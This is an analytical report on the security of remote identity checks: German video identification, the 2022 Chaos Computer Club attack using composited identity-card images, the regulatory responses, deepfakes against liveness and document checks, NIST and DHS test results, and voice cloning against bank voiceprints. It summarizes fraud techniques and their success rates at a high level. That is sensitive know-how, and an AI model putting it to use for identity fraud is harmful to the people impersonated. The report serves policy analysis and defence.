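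*Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zum Referentenentwurf der Verordnung zur geldwäscherechtlichen*, a 2024 submission by the German insurers' association (GDV), presents the evaluation as thorough and dates it to mid-2022. GDV reports that BaFin, BSI, the network agency and the federal criminal police examined the security of the procedure together and had no objection to its continued use. Tschirsich complains that BaFin took no account of tools for replacing the caller's face, which the company Sensity had already demonstrated. Neither is a neutral source on how thorough the evaluation was, because GDV was arguing for looser rules and Tschirsich for an end to the method.

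### The Chaos Computer Club demonstration

A few months after the evaluation, Tschirsich tested the method himself. His report of 8 August 2022 describes an attack that combines the images of two or more genuine identity documents. Software copies part of one card, such as the photograph, along with the holograms over it, onto the live picture of another. The attacker shows the altered picture on an ordinary television and films the screen for the call. It is not settled whether this counts as a presentation attack or an injection attack.

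Tschirsich used the attack to obtain a consenting patient's electronic health record. He passed the insurer's automated video check, asked the patient's doctors to upload their files, and could then read prescriptions, sick notes, diagnoses and treatment records. He then targeted six more providers inside and outside Europe, some with human employees on the call, and also created legally binding electronic signatures under a false identity. *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022), the association's announcement, gives the total as six solutions, slightly fewer than the report.

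Every attack succeeded and no provider noticed. The accounts were still open when Tschirsich published, even where he had warned the people responsible about this scenario beforehand. He later used data protection law to request the providers' recordings, and in one case the editing had left visible flaws in the stored video. The attacks undermine the government's 2019 reasoning more directly than any laboratory study, because false identifications had occurred in practice and gone undetected. They don't establish that criminals were using the technique.

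Preparation took one to two weeks, and the equipment was cheap consumer electronics, open-source software and red watercolour paint. Tschirsich rated the required attack potential as "enhanced-basic", using the same Common Criteria factors as BSI. His assumptions come to about 12 points: 2 for time, 6 for expert skill, 4 for moderately difficult access to the victim's document, and none for public information or standard equipment. If access counts as easy, the total drops to 9, just inside the lowest band. Either way, video identification fails to meet BSI's lowest level, "normal", which requires resistance to enhanced-basic attacks.

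The rating is the attacker's own, but it is not especially harsh. He scored the attack as requiring an expert because nobody had proved that a layperson could follow the steps, though he thought one could. Without that requirement, the score would be 6 points lower. He also expected his publication to make the attack easier. The main limit on abuse was access to documents. To take over a particular person's identity, an attacker needed a suitable set of genuine cards, and the simplest way to get one was to hold the victim's own card briefly.

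Tschirsich did all this with conventional image processing and no generative model. His method for tracking the card in the picture dated from 2006. German video identification therefore began to erode before generative AI was widely available. Generated faces later added a way to attack the comparison between the person and the photograph, but the document check had already failed without them.

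The providers were partly to blame. BaFin's circular required the security features to match the genuine ones "in form and content", yet Tschirsich found that providers checked whether a hologram was present but paid little or no attention to what it showed. Stricter compliance would have made his attack harder, though in his view not impossible. Because he did not name the providers he defeated or identify which of them were working under BaFin's rules, the financial sector could treat the affair as if it did not concern them.

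### Two regulators, two responses

The health sector reacted within days. The CCC informed the supervisory authorities at the beginning of the week, and by 10 August gematik had prohibited video identification in its network until further notice. In the financial sector, BaFin reexamined the method and, according to GDV, confirmed in early 2023 that firms could keep using it. GDV says manipulation outside the financial sector ("außerhalb des Finanzsektors") prompted the review.

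There are reasons to treat banks and health records differently. A bank can monitor a new account, limit transfers and freeze the money, but nobody can withdraw a diagnosis once a stranger has read it. A patient record also already belongs to a real person, so an impostor gains something valuable as soon as the check fails. But the document check in a bank's video call is open to the same kind of manipulation. If BaFin relied on later monitoring to limit the damage, it accepted less reliable identification in exchange for convenience. That choice is defensible, but it is not the one that the "face to face" interpretation describes.

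The banks had a strong practical argument for keeping video identification. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the joint committee of German banking associations, estimated in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf der GwVideoIdentV* (2024) that customers offered both video and the eID chose video more than 80 percent of the time. About 30 percent of identifications involved people with foreign documents and no eID. By 2024, an abrupt ban would have left banks without a remote method for many of those customers. The health sector had managed an abrupt halt, but the people it served were mostly German residents.

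### An ordinance left in draft

On 18 April 2024, the finance ministry published a draft ordinance, the GwVideoIdentV, that would have replaced BaFin's circular with binding law. In June 2017, Parliament had given the ministry the power to write such an ordinance, but the ministry had never used it. According to PayTechLaw's *Video identification*, a procedure that met the ordinance's requirements would have been legally presumed suitable. This presumption is close to a safe harbour, and the ministry wanted to extend it beyond the firms BaFin supervises to everyone with duties under the Money Laundering Act.

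In return the ministry proposed much stricter checks, drawing on the joint ANSSI and BSI paper on remote proofing. It wanted acceptable documents to have an optical security feature over the photograph, a second portrait, and embossing or another feature that people can feel. Employees would have had to compare all personal data hidden in the security features with the printed text. They would also have had to end a call if the customer took longer than a second to react, as a precaution against software that needs time to process the picture. Any firm offering video identification would have had to offer the eID as an alternative in every application process.

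The draft also allowed banks to test fully automated checks, provided that BSI first confirmed in a brief examination that comparable security could not be ruled out. Banks could not use the trials for high-risk customers. Each trial was meant to establish whether the automated check was as secure as a video call with a human employee. That benchmark was flawed because a new method could pass by matching one whose security had already eroded.

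The ordinance would have expired automatically once new EU rules applied, which the banks expected by 2027 at the latest. The ministry regarded video identification as a temporary step towards electronic IDs and was in effect setting an end date for it.

### What the banks and insurers objected to

Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft called the draft a de facto ban. It estimated that 15 of the 20 foreign documents that firms checked most often would no longer have qualified.

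| Proposed requirement for the document | Share of documents in use that it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Optical security feature over the photograph | 19% |
| Embossing or a feature that people can feel | 52%, including German documents |
| Second portrait | 26% |

These are the banks' own figures, and IDnow raised the same objection in its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register. Even if the figures are somewhat too high, the draft would have sharply reduced the use of video identification. The banks warned of EU infringement proceedings, because residents of other countries with foreign identity cards would have had no way to identify themselves from home.

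Some of their other objections are also evidence against video identification itself. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft wrote that second portraits were often too small or blurred to compare on video, and that it was unclear how anyone could examine a card's surface through a camera. Both points are probably right. But the ministry had asked for those checks because the existing ones were no longer enough, so if no workable video call can include them, video calls are not an adequate way to verify identity.

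Both groups opposed the duty to offer an eID. GDV argued that the law allowed the ministry to approve additional methods but not to favour one over another, and it wanted at least twelve months to adapt if the duty survived. The banks pointed out that they would have to rebuild their application forms twice, because they would soon have to accept the European digital identity wallet, a phone app for official credentials. Their concern about duplicate work was reasonable, though a chip card had been available to them for well over a decade.

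GDV and Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft disagreed about the automatic repeal. GDV wanted the ministry to delete it because, in GDV's reading, nothing in the new EU regulation prohibited video identification. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft accepted the end date but argued that three years was too short to justify adapting established procedures. It wanted the ministry to leave the financial sector under the 2017 circular and apply the ordinance only to everyone else. An end date can thus protect an eroded method until then, because there is little reason to pay for improving a method that will soon be abolished.

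The ministry seems never to have adopted the ordinance. IDnow's lobbying register entry, *Verordnung zur geldwäscherechtlichen Identifizierung durch Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV)* (2024), still referred only to the April 2024 draft in a version dated 27 July 2026. The register isn't an official record of legislation, but IDnow had every reason to follow the ordinance closely. The financial sector in effect got what it had asked for, and the 2017 requirements for the video call remained the working standard nine years after BSI began presenting an attack on them.

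### The European rules from July 2027

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027 and replaces much of the national law on which BaFin's circular is based. It leaves the details of customer checks to technical standards drafted by AMLA, a new EU authority in Frankfurt, and adopted by the European Commission.

The European Banking Authority prepared the first version in October 2025. According to *Germany*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, this version kept video identification only as a narrow fallback. A firm could use it if a solution that complied with the eIDAS regulation was unavailable, unreasonable or disproportionate, and had to meet a list of safeguards. AMLA's own draft of February 2026 added a burden of proof. As the law firm HSF Kramer reads it, a firm that used another remote method would have to explain why it could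 not verify the customer in person or through an eIDAS solution. HSF Kramer noted that AMLA had not made clear when such a solution counts as "not available".

This approach abandons Germany's 2014 interpretation, which treated a video call as a kind of meeting and applied the general rules to it. AMLA's February draft classed video calls as a remote method and ranked them below both in-person meetings and electronic ID. German banks had foreseen this risk, and in 2024 Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft had asked the finance ministry to keep treating video callers as present.

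EBF (2026), the European Banking Federation's response to AMLA's consultation, objected that the draft ranked the methods although the regulation does not. The federation argued that firms would feel obliged to use eIDAS solutions wherever they existed, even though the regulation was supposed to be neutral between technologies. It wanted AMLA to delete the duty to justify or state that firms may choose the method. It also asked AMLA to allow existing remote methods until certified electronic solutions were widely available and working.

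IDnow made the opposite objection, arguing in *AMLA rewrites AML rules* that the regulation recognises only two ways to verify a remote customer, an electronic ID of level substantial or high and a qualified trust service. It concluded that AMLA had no authority to offer a fallback, and that scanning documents remotely would open exploitable gaps. Two years earlier, IDnow had asked the finance ministry to keep the circular's more lenient document requirements, so its position had shifted with either the rules or its products.

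Both objections depend on how the regulation is read, but the federation's practical point is easier to assess. Wallets have to exist before customers can use them, and many foreign customers of German banks have no eID at all, so a temporary alternative is hard to avoid for them. But Germany's experience shows the risk of allowing a method "until" another is ready. Officials called video identification a bridge in 2019 and again in 2022, without saying how many people had to be using the eID before video could be withdrawn. Wider availability might not be enough either, since four out of five customers with a choice took the video call. A duty to justify the fallback would at least give banks a reason to steer customers away from it.

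AMLA completed its version on 30 September 2026. It revised the text in light of 325 consultation responses, according to its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). PayTechLaw describes the result as considerably more flexible than the February draft and four articles shorter. The standards still cover other digital methods alongside documents and eIDAS credentials, according to Liang's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (2026), so the revision kept the route for remote checks outside eIDAS.

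The law firm A&L Goodbody gave 10 July 2026 as AMLA's deadline for submitting the standards, a year before the regulation applies. AMLA announced the submission on 1 October and proposed that the standards apply six months after they enter into force. They would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027 to apply from the same day as the regulation. If the Commission takes longer, firms will be subject to the regulation for some time without detailed rules on which remote checks are acceptable.

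Existing customers will be affected later still. AMLA confirmed at a public hearing, according to Mondaq, that firms need not update every customer file by July 2027 and can start with the riskiest ones. An account that an impostor opened by video in 2019 may therefore remain open for some time after the rules on video identification change.

Video identification may also remain part of the methods that are supposed to replace it. Qualified trust services are among the preferred options, but a provider may have issued the customer's qualified certificate after a video call. Tschirsich obtained his false signatures by defeating the video check that came before the certificate. A bank that accepts a signature based on a certificate issued this way in 2027 may comply fully with the European rules and still depend on an earlier video check.

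## How generated faces and documents affect remote identity checks

Tschirsich defeated video identification in 2022 by altering the image of the identity card, without changing his own face. Generated faces threaten the rest of the check, which compares the applicant with the portrait on the card and tests whether the applicant is really present. In many apps, software does all of this and no employee speaks to the applicant.

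### From the camera to the decision

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote check into three technical parts: document inspection, face matching and liveness detection. The footage has to reach those parts first, and the provider has to combine their results afterwards. The table shows every step for Ines, who is again applying for a loan in Marta's name.

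| Link | What should happen | How generated media can enter | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The phone films the card and the applicant | Ines shows the camera a screen, print or mask | Share of presentation attacks accepted |
| Transmission | The app sends the camera's footage to the provider | Software substitutes a generated video | Share of injection attacks accepted |
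| Document inspection | The provider decides whether the card is genuine | Ines submits a generated or altered card | Share of forgeries accepted and of genuine cards rejected |
| Liveness detection | The provider confirms that a living person is present | A generated face blinks and turns on request | Share of attacks accepted and of genuine users rejected |
| Face match | Software compares the face with the card's portrait | The generated face resembles Marta | How often the software confuses two people |
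| Decision | The provider weighs the results and any other signs of fraud | Not directly, but earlier errors carry over | Fraud discovered after approval |

Ines can falsify either the portrait on the card or the face shown to the camera. If she puts her own portrait on Marta's card, she can show the camera her real face. She then passes liveness detection and face matching even though both work correctly, so the provider has to detect the forged card or compare the portrait with the issuer's records.

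If she takes on Marta's face instead, she can pass both face tests. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) models a check that accepts an applicant when the face matches the document and the video shows a living person. A live deepfake (generated or altered footage of a real person) can match the document because it looks like Marta, and can pass as a living person because it reproduces whatever movement the app requests.

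This weakness is not new. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a face animated from a single photograph could get past representative commercial liveness systems. Outside testers later reported similar findings for commercial identity-checking providers. Sensity's 2022 test is part of this history, but Sensity sells deepfake detection, and a 2022 result is weak evidence about products on sale now.

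### What the Homeland Security tests measured

The best public evidence on commercial products comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tests them at a facility in Maryland with paid volunteers and ordinary smartphones. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the first series of tests. The series covered six active liveness systems, which ask the user to do something, and 15 passive ones, which only analyse the images. The department gathered 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2 percent, but one system got 88 percent of them wrong.

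In 2025 the department ran a second series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with a threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. Face matching did best, with ten of 16 systems meeting all the thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But in the first series, impostors who shared their victim's demographic characteristics succeeded ten times as often as random ones, and a generated face can resemble the victim far more closely than those impostors did.

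Document inspection did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of seven systems met the threshold for false acceptance. The forgeries came through a Homeland Security investigations laboratory. One system rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine cards but accepted 13.8 percent of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine cards and accepted over 10 percent of the forgeries. The best system met the department's stricter goal for false acceptance and its threshold for false rejection, so the task is possible. A forger using an image generator may not need a very good forgery to get past the other systems.

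Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives results for six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. Three of the active systems met the threshold for stopping attacks. One of the three stopped every attack; Identy.io submitted it, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Eight of the passive systems met the threshold for accepting genuine users, but only Paravision's also met the threshold for stopping attacks, accepting 1.7 percent of them. This may be because vendors tune passive products to avoid annoying customers.

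All of these were presentation attacks, so the scores are not success rates for injected video.

Howard and colleagues show that systems may perform worse in use than in the laboratory. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers on three phone models and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1 percent of genuine users. They considered a system adequate if it rejected fewer than 3 percent on every phone. Seven of the nine met this standard in office light with staff guiding the volunteer, four when an app took the picture automatically, and one in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66 percent of volunteers photographed with an iPhone in the dark.

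The study included no attacks, but its results matter for security. Nearly all applicants are genuine, so a bank that keeps rejecting customers in the evening will feel pressure to loosen the system's settings. Howard and colleagues warn that loosening a fragile system can weaken its detection of attacks even in good light. The bank would then be using a less secure system than the one it saw tested.

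### Can software or people recognise a deepfake?

A provider can add a detector, software trained to distinguish generated media from genuine media. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that users of social media and a free detection site flagged as suspicious in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. Open-source detectors that had scored almost perfectly on older collections lost about half their AUC on video and nearly as much on images. The best commercial detectors classified 78 percent of the videos and 82 percent of the images correctly. When the researchers retrained the open-source detectors on part of the new material, the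 best one reached 75 percent accuracy on video. This suggests that much of the commercial detectors' advantage comes from fresher training data, and that a detector will get worse over time unless it is retrained.

Later work is consistent with that. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one of the same open-source methods to 81 percent on the images, mostly through better tuning. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, generated more than 500,000 deepfake images with identity verification in mind. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60 percent AUC, and ordinary image compression could make the results significantly worse. Their code is in a repository owned by Sumsub, which sells identity checks.

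*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026), the most recent and smallest comparison, tested 36 detectors, five of them commercial, on 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial products had the best median performance. Because 79 of the images were fake, a detector that labelled every image fake would be 79 percent accurate, so the study ranked detectors by a measure that gives such a detector zero. Some detectors ranked the images well from real to fake but had a badly chosen default cut-off between the two. Only 21 images were genuine, so a single mistake on one of them moves the false alarm rate by almost five percentage points, and small differences between products mean little.

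*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a benchmark can be valid for classifying media and still not show that anyone prevented an attack. Fakes could be easier to detect in an identity check than on a social media feed, because the provider controls the framing and can ask for another take, but they could also be harder to detect, because the attacker can practise against the particular app.

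When genuine applicants far outnumber impostors, a detector can also flag many more genuine applicants than fake ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants use generated video, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. It will flag 80 impostors and 19,980 genuine applicants, so about one flag in 250 will be correct. These figures are invented, but the error rates are not far from those of the best commercial video detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A bank could not reject everyone flagged, and a human reviewer who saw about 250 genuine applicants for every impostor would probably start approving flagged applicants by habit.

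How much the reviewer would add is also unclear. Which? (2026), the British consumer group, asked members of the public to pick out the deepfakes from a set of real and fake videos, and 70 percent misclassified at least one. This figure may make people seem worse at the task than they are. In a test with ten videos, someone who judged each one correctly 89 percent of the time would still make at least one mistake in about 69 percent of attempts.

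Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts are at least 90 percent accurate, but they infer this from how often two analysts agreed, and both can be wrong. The analysts could also search for the original footage and read what fact-checkers had written about it. An agent on a live call with a stranger has nothing comparable to look up, so this estimate doesn't transfer well to identity checks.

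### Fraud cases, warnings and vendors' counts

On 17 June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a man who had spent months opening accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with edited photographs of real people. He opened 47 accounts, some of which were used for fraud in which callers pose as bank staff, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto’s van slachtoffers* (2026). He was sentenced to two and a half years, six months of it suspended, and owes the bank just over €13,000 in damages, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

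A Spanish case is closer to the German one. Police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks at a company that issues digital certificates. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used face-changing software and forged documents, with a custom lighting rig to imitate the documents' security features. His software failed briefly and exposed his real face to the camera. If the police are right, he did roughly what Tschirsich had done, which no criminal was known to have done in 2022.

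Neither case shows how common the fraud is. Investigators probably haven't found every such fraudster, since the Dutch bank approved dozens of false accounts and the Spanish suspect was given away by his own equipment. But Biometric Update's *Deepfakes advance from enough heart for romance scams to thwarting detection* reported in 2025 that one Nigerian fraudster had told the news site 404 Media that the tools were good enough for romance scams but not yet reliable against identity checks. This is one person's opinion and is now old for this field, but he had no reason to exaggerate how well the checks work.

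Official warnings also describe what is possible more than how often it happens. A 2021 FBI alert concerned cyber and foreign influence operations (Biometric Update's *Deepfakes were scoffed at last year; FBI issues a warning this year*). By 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore was warning specifically that criminals can use synthetic media and forged documents to defeat checks on new customers. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), which summarises that warning, adds that deepfakes have already caused financial losses worldwide. Those losses include scams in which a deepfake deceives an employee or a relative and no identity check takes place.

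Vendors publish the most dramatic numbers. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that Entrust's deepfake detections rose 165 percent in a year. iProov (2026) reports that injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew 740 percent in 2025. These percentages have no known denominator, which is a more basic problem than both companies' interest in selling defences.

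Suppose a vendor handles 10 million checks in one year and 20 million in the next, and in both years one applicant in 5,000 uses a deepfake. The vendor's detector catches 40 percent of the deepfakes in the first year and, after an improvement, 53 percent in the second. The number detected rises from 800 to 2,120, an increase of 165 percent, although applicants are no more likely to use one. The count could just as easily understate a real increase, because it omits the deepfakes that the detector missed. Such a growth figure is reasonable evidence that attacks occur, but almost no evidence of how much risk an individual bank faces.

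### What NIST requires

In NIST's 2025 guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues address forged media and injection together. They set both requirements (marked "SHALL") and recommendations (marked "SHOULD") for remote sessions that rely on captured documents, biometrics or video.

| Control | Force |
|---|---|
| Technical checks that a genuine sensor produced the media | SHALL |
| Analysis of all submitted media for signs of forgery or tampering | SHALL |
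| Testing of automated image analysis on available fakes and on genuine media | SHALL |
| Records of the fakes tested and the share missed, for client organisations on request | SHALL |
| Authenticated, protected channels for all exchanges | SHALL |
| Manual review to catch the software's errors | SHOULD |
| A passive means of detecting forged media in every capture scenario | SHOULD |
| Authentication of the camera or proof that the device is trustworthy | SHOULD |
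| A search for traces of known generative AI tools | SHOULD |
| Live sessions: agents trained to spot signs of manipulation, such as delay or uneven skin tone | SHALL |
| Live sessions: random requests, such as moving an object in front of the face | SHALL |

The rule on deepfakes is worded the same at IAL1 and IAL2, the two levels that allow remote proofing, so an agency that moves from IAL1 to IAL2 gets no stricter rule. IAL3's on-site sessions avoid most of the problem because they don't rely on the applicant's own camera.

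The rule on forged media sets no numerical limit like the 7 percent limit for liveness systems or the 10 percent limit on the share of forgeries that document software may accept. A provider whose image analysis misses half of all deepfakes could apparently still comply if it tested the software, recorded the result and showed it to any client who asked. A fixed limit might have given false assurance, because detectors quickly lose accuracy on new material. But the rule relies on clients to ask for the test result and understand it.

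NIST's testing rules are also weaker for document inspection, where the Homeland Security results were worst. Independent bodies must (SHALL) periodically test a provider's face matching and attack detection, but NIST only recommends (SHOULD) the same testing for document inspection. The provider must publish any document inspection results it has, but these may come from its own tests.

### Do layered defences keep pace?

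The main argument for optimism is that an attacker has to get past every control. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends layering controls throughout a session and treats AI as a means of carrying out known attacks, not as a separate threat. Layering has some experimental support. NIST evaluated 82 passive liveness algorithms in 2023, and Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several of them improved performance.

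NIST's limits allow a system to accept up to 7 percent of fake faces and 10 percent of forged cards. At those rates, an impostor who needs to pass both checks will succeed 0.7 percent of the time, if the two failures are independent. Someone making 38 attempts, as the Spanish suspect allegedly did, would have about a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With genuine stolen cards, the impostor only has to fool the face check, and the chance rises to 94 percent. Limits on repeated attempts from the same device are therefore a valuable extra layer, although police linked the suspect to 24 devices and more than 320 phone lines.

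The calculation assumes that the controls are independent, which BSI already doubted in 2018 for controls that examine the same video. Controls that don't rely on the video are therefore worth more. NIST requires the provider to send a notice of proofing to an address or phone number it has validated, so the real Marta may learn that somebody has enrolled in her name. Better image generation does not stop this notice, but the notice arrives after the enrolment.

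The objection to layering controls is that each added control can also erode. NIST's requirement that users move an object in front of their face closely resembles BaFin's 2017 requirement that they pass a hand across it. Both assume that a false face visibly distorts when something covers it. Agents must learn to notice delay and uneven skin tone, but these are faults in particular software, and its developers have good reason to fix them.

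New defences may be defeated too. In *Svindlere kopierer ansiktet ditt* (Johnsen, 2026), a professor at the Norwegian university NTNU calls the contest between fraudsters and defenders a game of cat and mouse. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* proposes comparing a selfie with readings from the phone's motion sensors, because someone holding a phone moves it slightly and an injected video may come with no matching movement. The first dataset covers only 30 people and uses stand-ins for real attacks. CyberSec24 reports that criminals already use software that imitates the phone submitting the video, and imitating its motion readings seems a natural next step.

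A provider that keeps replacing controls as they stop working could stay ahead of attackers for a long time, as spam filters have more or less done. In comments on NIST's draft, EPIC and ACLU (2023), two American civil liberties organisations, argued that such an arms race is bad public policy because constantly changing checks alienate users and create new barriers for people claiming benefits. The first Homeland Security series provides some support for this objection, since active liveness systems failed 9 percent of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over.

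The two groups wanted NIST to move from repeated remote collection of biometrics to checks that stay on the user's own device and help from a person, live or face to face. A check on the device can authenticate a returning user, but it does not replace identity proofing.

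## Voice authentication

Banks and public agencies use voiceprints to recognise returning callers, so a voiceprint login is authentication, not identity proofing. It works over any telephone and requires no app, card reader, camera or memorised password, which helps people who are blind, struggle with small screens or don't own a smartphone. EPIC and ACLU wrote in 2023 that the method had spread rapidly over the previous few years, especially in banking. Cheap voice cloning arrived at about the same time. A cloning tool uses a recording of someone, often only a few minutes long, to speak any text in that person's voice.

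### From a recording to a score

Suppose Marta enrolls with her bank. She repeats a set phrase a few times, or the bank's software listens while she talks to an agent. The software cuts the recording into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies. A neural network then turns these measurements into a single list of numbers, typically a few hundred, called a voiceprint. Its developers have trained it on thousands of speakers so that two recordings produce similar voiceprints only if they come from the same person.

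When somebody later calls as Marta, the software makes a second list from the call and compares the two. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The table uses invented voiceprints of only three numbers each.

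| Recording | Voiceprint | Similarity to Marta's enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Marta at enrolment | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| Marta on a later call | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.96 |
| Ines in her own voice | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 |
| Ines using a clone of Marta | (0.80, 0.48, 0.36) | 0.93 |

Marta doesn't score 1 on her later call, perhaps because she has a cold, a cheap headset or traffic behind her. The bank therefore can't demand a perfect match and has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the bank accepts impostors (false accepts, or false matches), and if it is too high, the bank turns away customers (false rejects, or false non-matches). According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the authentication volume of its 2025 guidelines, operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a rejected customer can try again or use another method. For any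 biometric used to log in, NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 and recommends a false non-match rate below 5 percent.

The one-in-10,000 limit, like NIST's matching limit for face checks at sign-up, covers only impostors who present their own voice or face. A system can therefore meet the limit and still accept almost every clone.

### What a good clone does to the threshold

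The next example, also invented, uses a scoring scale from 0 to 100. Genuine customers score 80 on average, strangers using their own voices score 40, and clones score 76. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 5, 8 and 6 points respectively.

| Threshold | Genuine customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | under 0.01% | 1 in 160 | 99.6% |
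| 70 | 2.3% | 1 in 11,000 | 84% |
| 75 | 16% | 1 in 160,000 | 57% |
| 80 | 50% | 1 in 3.5 million | 25% |
| 85 | 84% | 1 in 110 million | 7% |

With a threshold of 70, the system meets both of NIST's limits on error rates but accepts 84 percent of clones. NIST recommends that login systems accept fewer than 7 percent of faked biometrics in testing. To meet that recommendation, the bank would have to raise its threshold to 85, and it would then reject 84 percent of its own customers.

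A threshold can separate clones from genuine calls only as far as their scores differ. If clones scored exactly like the customer, the bank would accept the same share of clones as of genuine calls at any threshold. Better speaker recognition may not help much either, because cloning software is designed to copy the same features that identify Marta despite a cold or a bad line.

So the bank needs a second test to detect whether the speech is synthetic, regardless of whose voice it resembles. This is liveness detection for voices, and it is hard to do over the telephone. The bank doesn't control the caller's microphone, so Ines can play the clone aloud or feed it straight into the call. Traditional phone lines also discard much of the sound spectrum, including detail that a detector could use.

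### Attacks, detectors and listeners

Kassis and Hengartner (2023), computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, attacked systems that had this second test. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, they altered synthetic speech to remove the traces that detectors use to identify it. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time with one four-second attempt and over 40 percent of the time with less than 30 seconds of attempts. Against less sophisticated systems, the success rate reached 99 percent within six attempts.

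The two Amazon figures are consistent, since an attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has tested attack detection, before it requires a delay of at least 30 seconds, so a limit on attempts slows such an attacker more than it stops them. Cloning tools and defences have both changed since 2023, and these success rates may no longer hold for any product on sale.

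ASVspoof, a series of research competitions that began in 2015, tests the detectors on their own. The organisers supply genuine and synthetic speech and compare entries by equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags genuine speech. In the 2021 competition, the best entry had an equal error rate of 1.3 percent on speech sent over telephone and internet call connections. On a separate task, with compressed audio and a much wider range of synthesis methods, the best entry's rate was 15.6 percent.

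The organisers built the telephone task from the synthesis methods of the 2019 competition, so the second task is probably a better guide to how detectors cope with unfamiliar tools. Even at 1.3 percent, a bank with a million genuine calls a month would wrongly flag 13,000 of them. It would presumably choose a more lenient setting, which would miss more clones.

Human agents would probably also miss many of the cloned voices that get past the software. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played clips to 529 people, who identified the fakes 73 percent of the time. Hearing examples first helped only slightly. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested newer clones. Listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time.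 They recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

The participants in both experiments knew that some of the voices were fake. A call-centre agent will probably do worse at spotting fakes, because the agent is trying to solve a customer's problem and has usually never heard the customer before. But an agent can ask an unexpected question and listen for an odd pause, which the participants could not do with recorded clips.

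### Journalists' tests on real phone lines

In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank, in Britain. He had made the clone with a commercial service from about five minutes of speech. The bank's automated line asked for his date of birth and then for the phrase "my voice is my password". Several attempts failed before he adjusted the clone and reached his balance and recent transactions. EPIC and ACLU cited this test and one other to NIST that spring.

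In the other test, a few weeks later, a Guardian journalist in Australia used about four minutes of his own speech to pass the voiceprint check at Centrelink, the government's benefits service. He also needed his customer reference number.

These tests show that the attack works on live systems, but they don't measure its success rate. Each journalist attacked a single account, his own, using recordings of himself, and already knew the date of birth or reference number. A criminal would have to obtain both the recordings and the data. This is not very hard for most victims, since dates of birth leak in bulk and many people have posted videos of themselves, but it takes some work for each one.

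Lloyds replied that voice login was optional, that it was more secure than traditional knowledge-based methods, and that the bank used several layers of protection. Voice login may well be more secure than those methods, because a thief can buy answers to security questions for thousands of people at once, while cloning thousands of voices takes longer. But knowledge-based methods were already weak, so improving on them is little evidence that a voiceprint is secure enough to give a caller access to an account.

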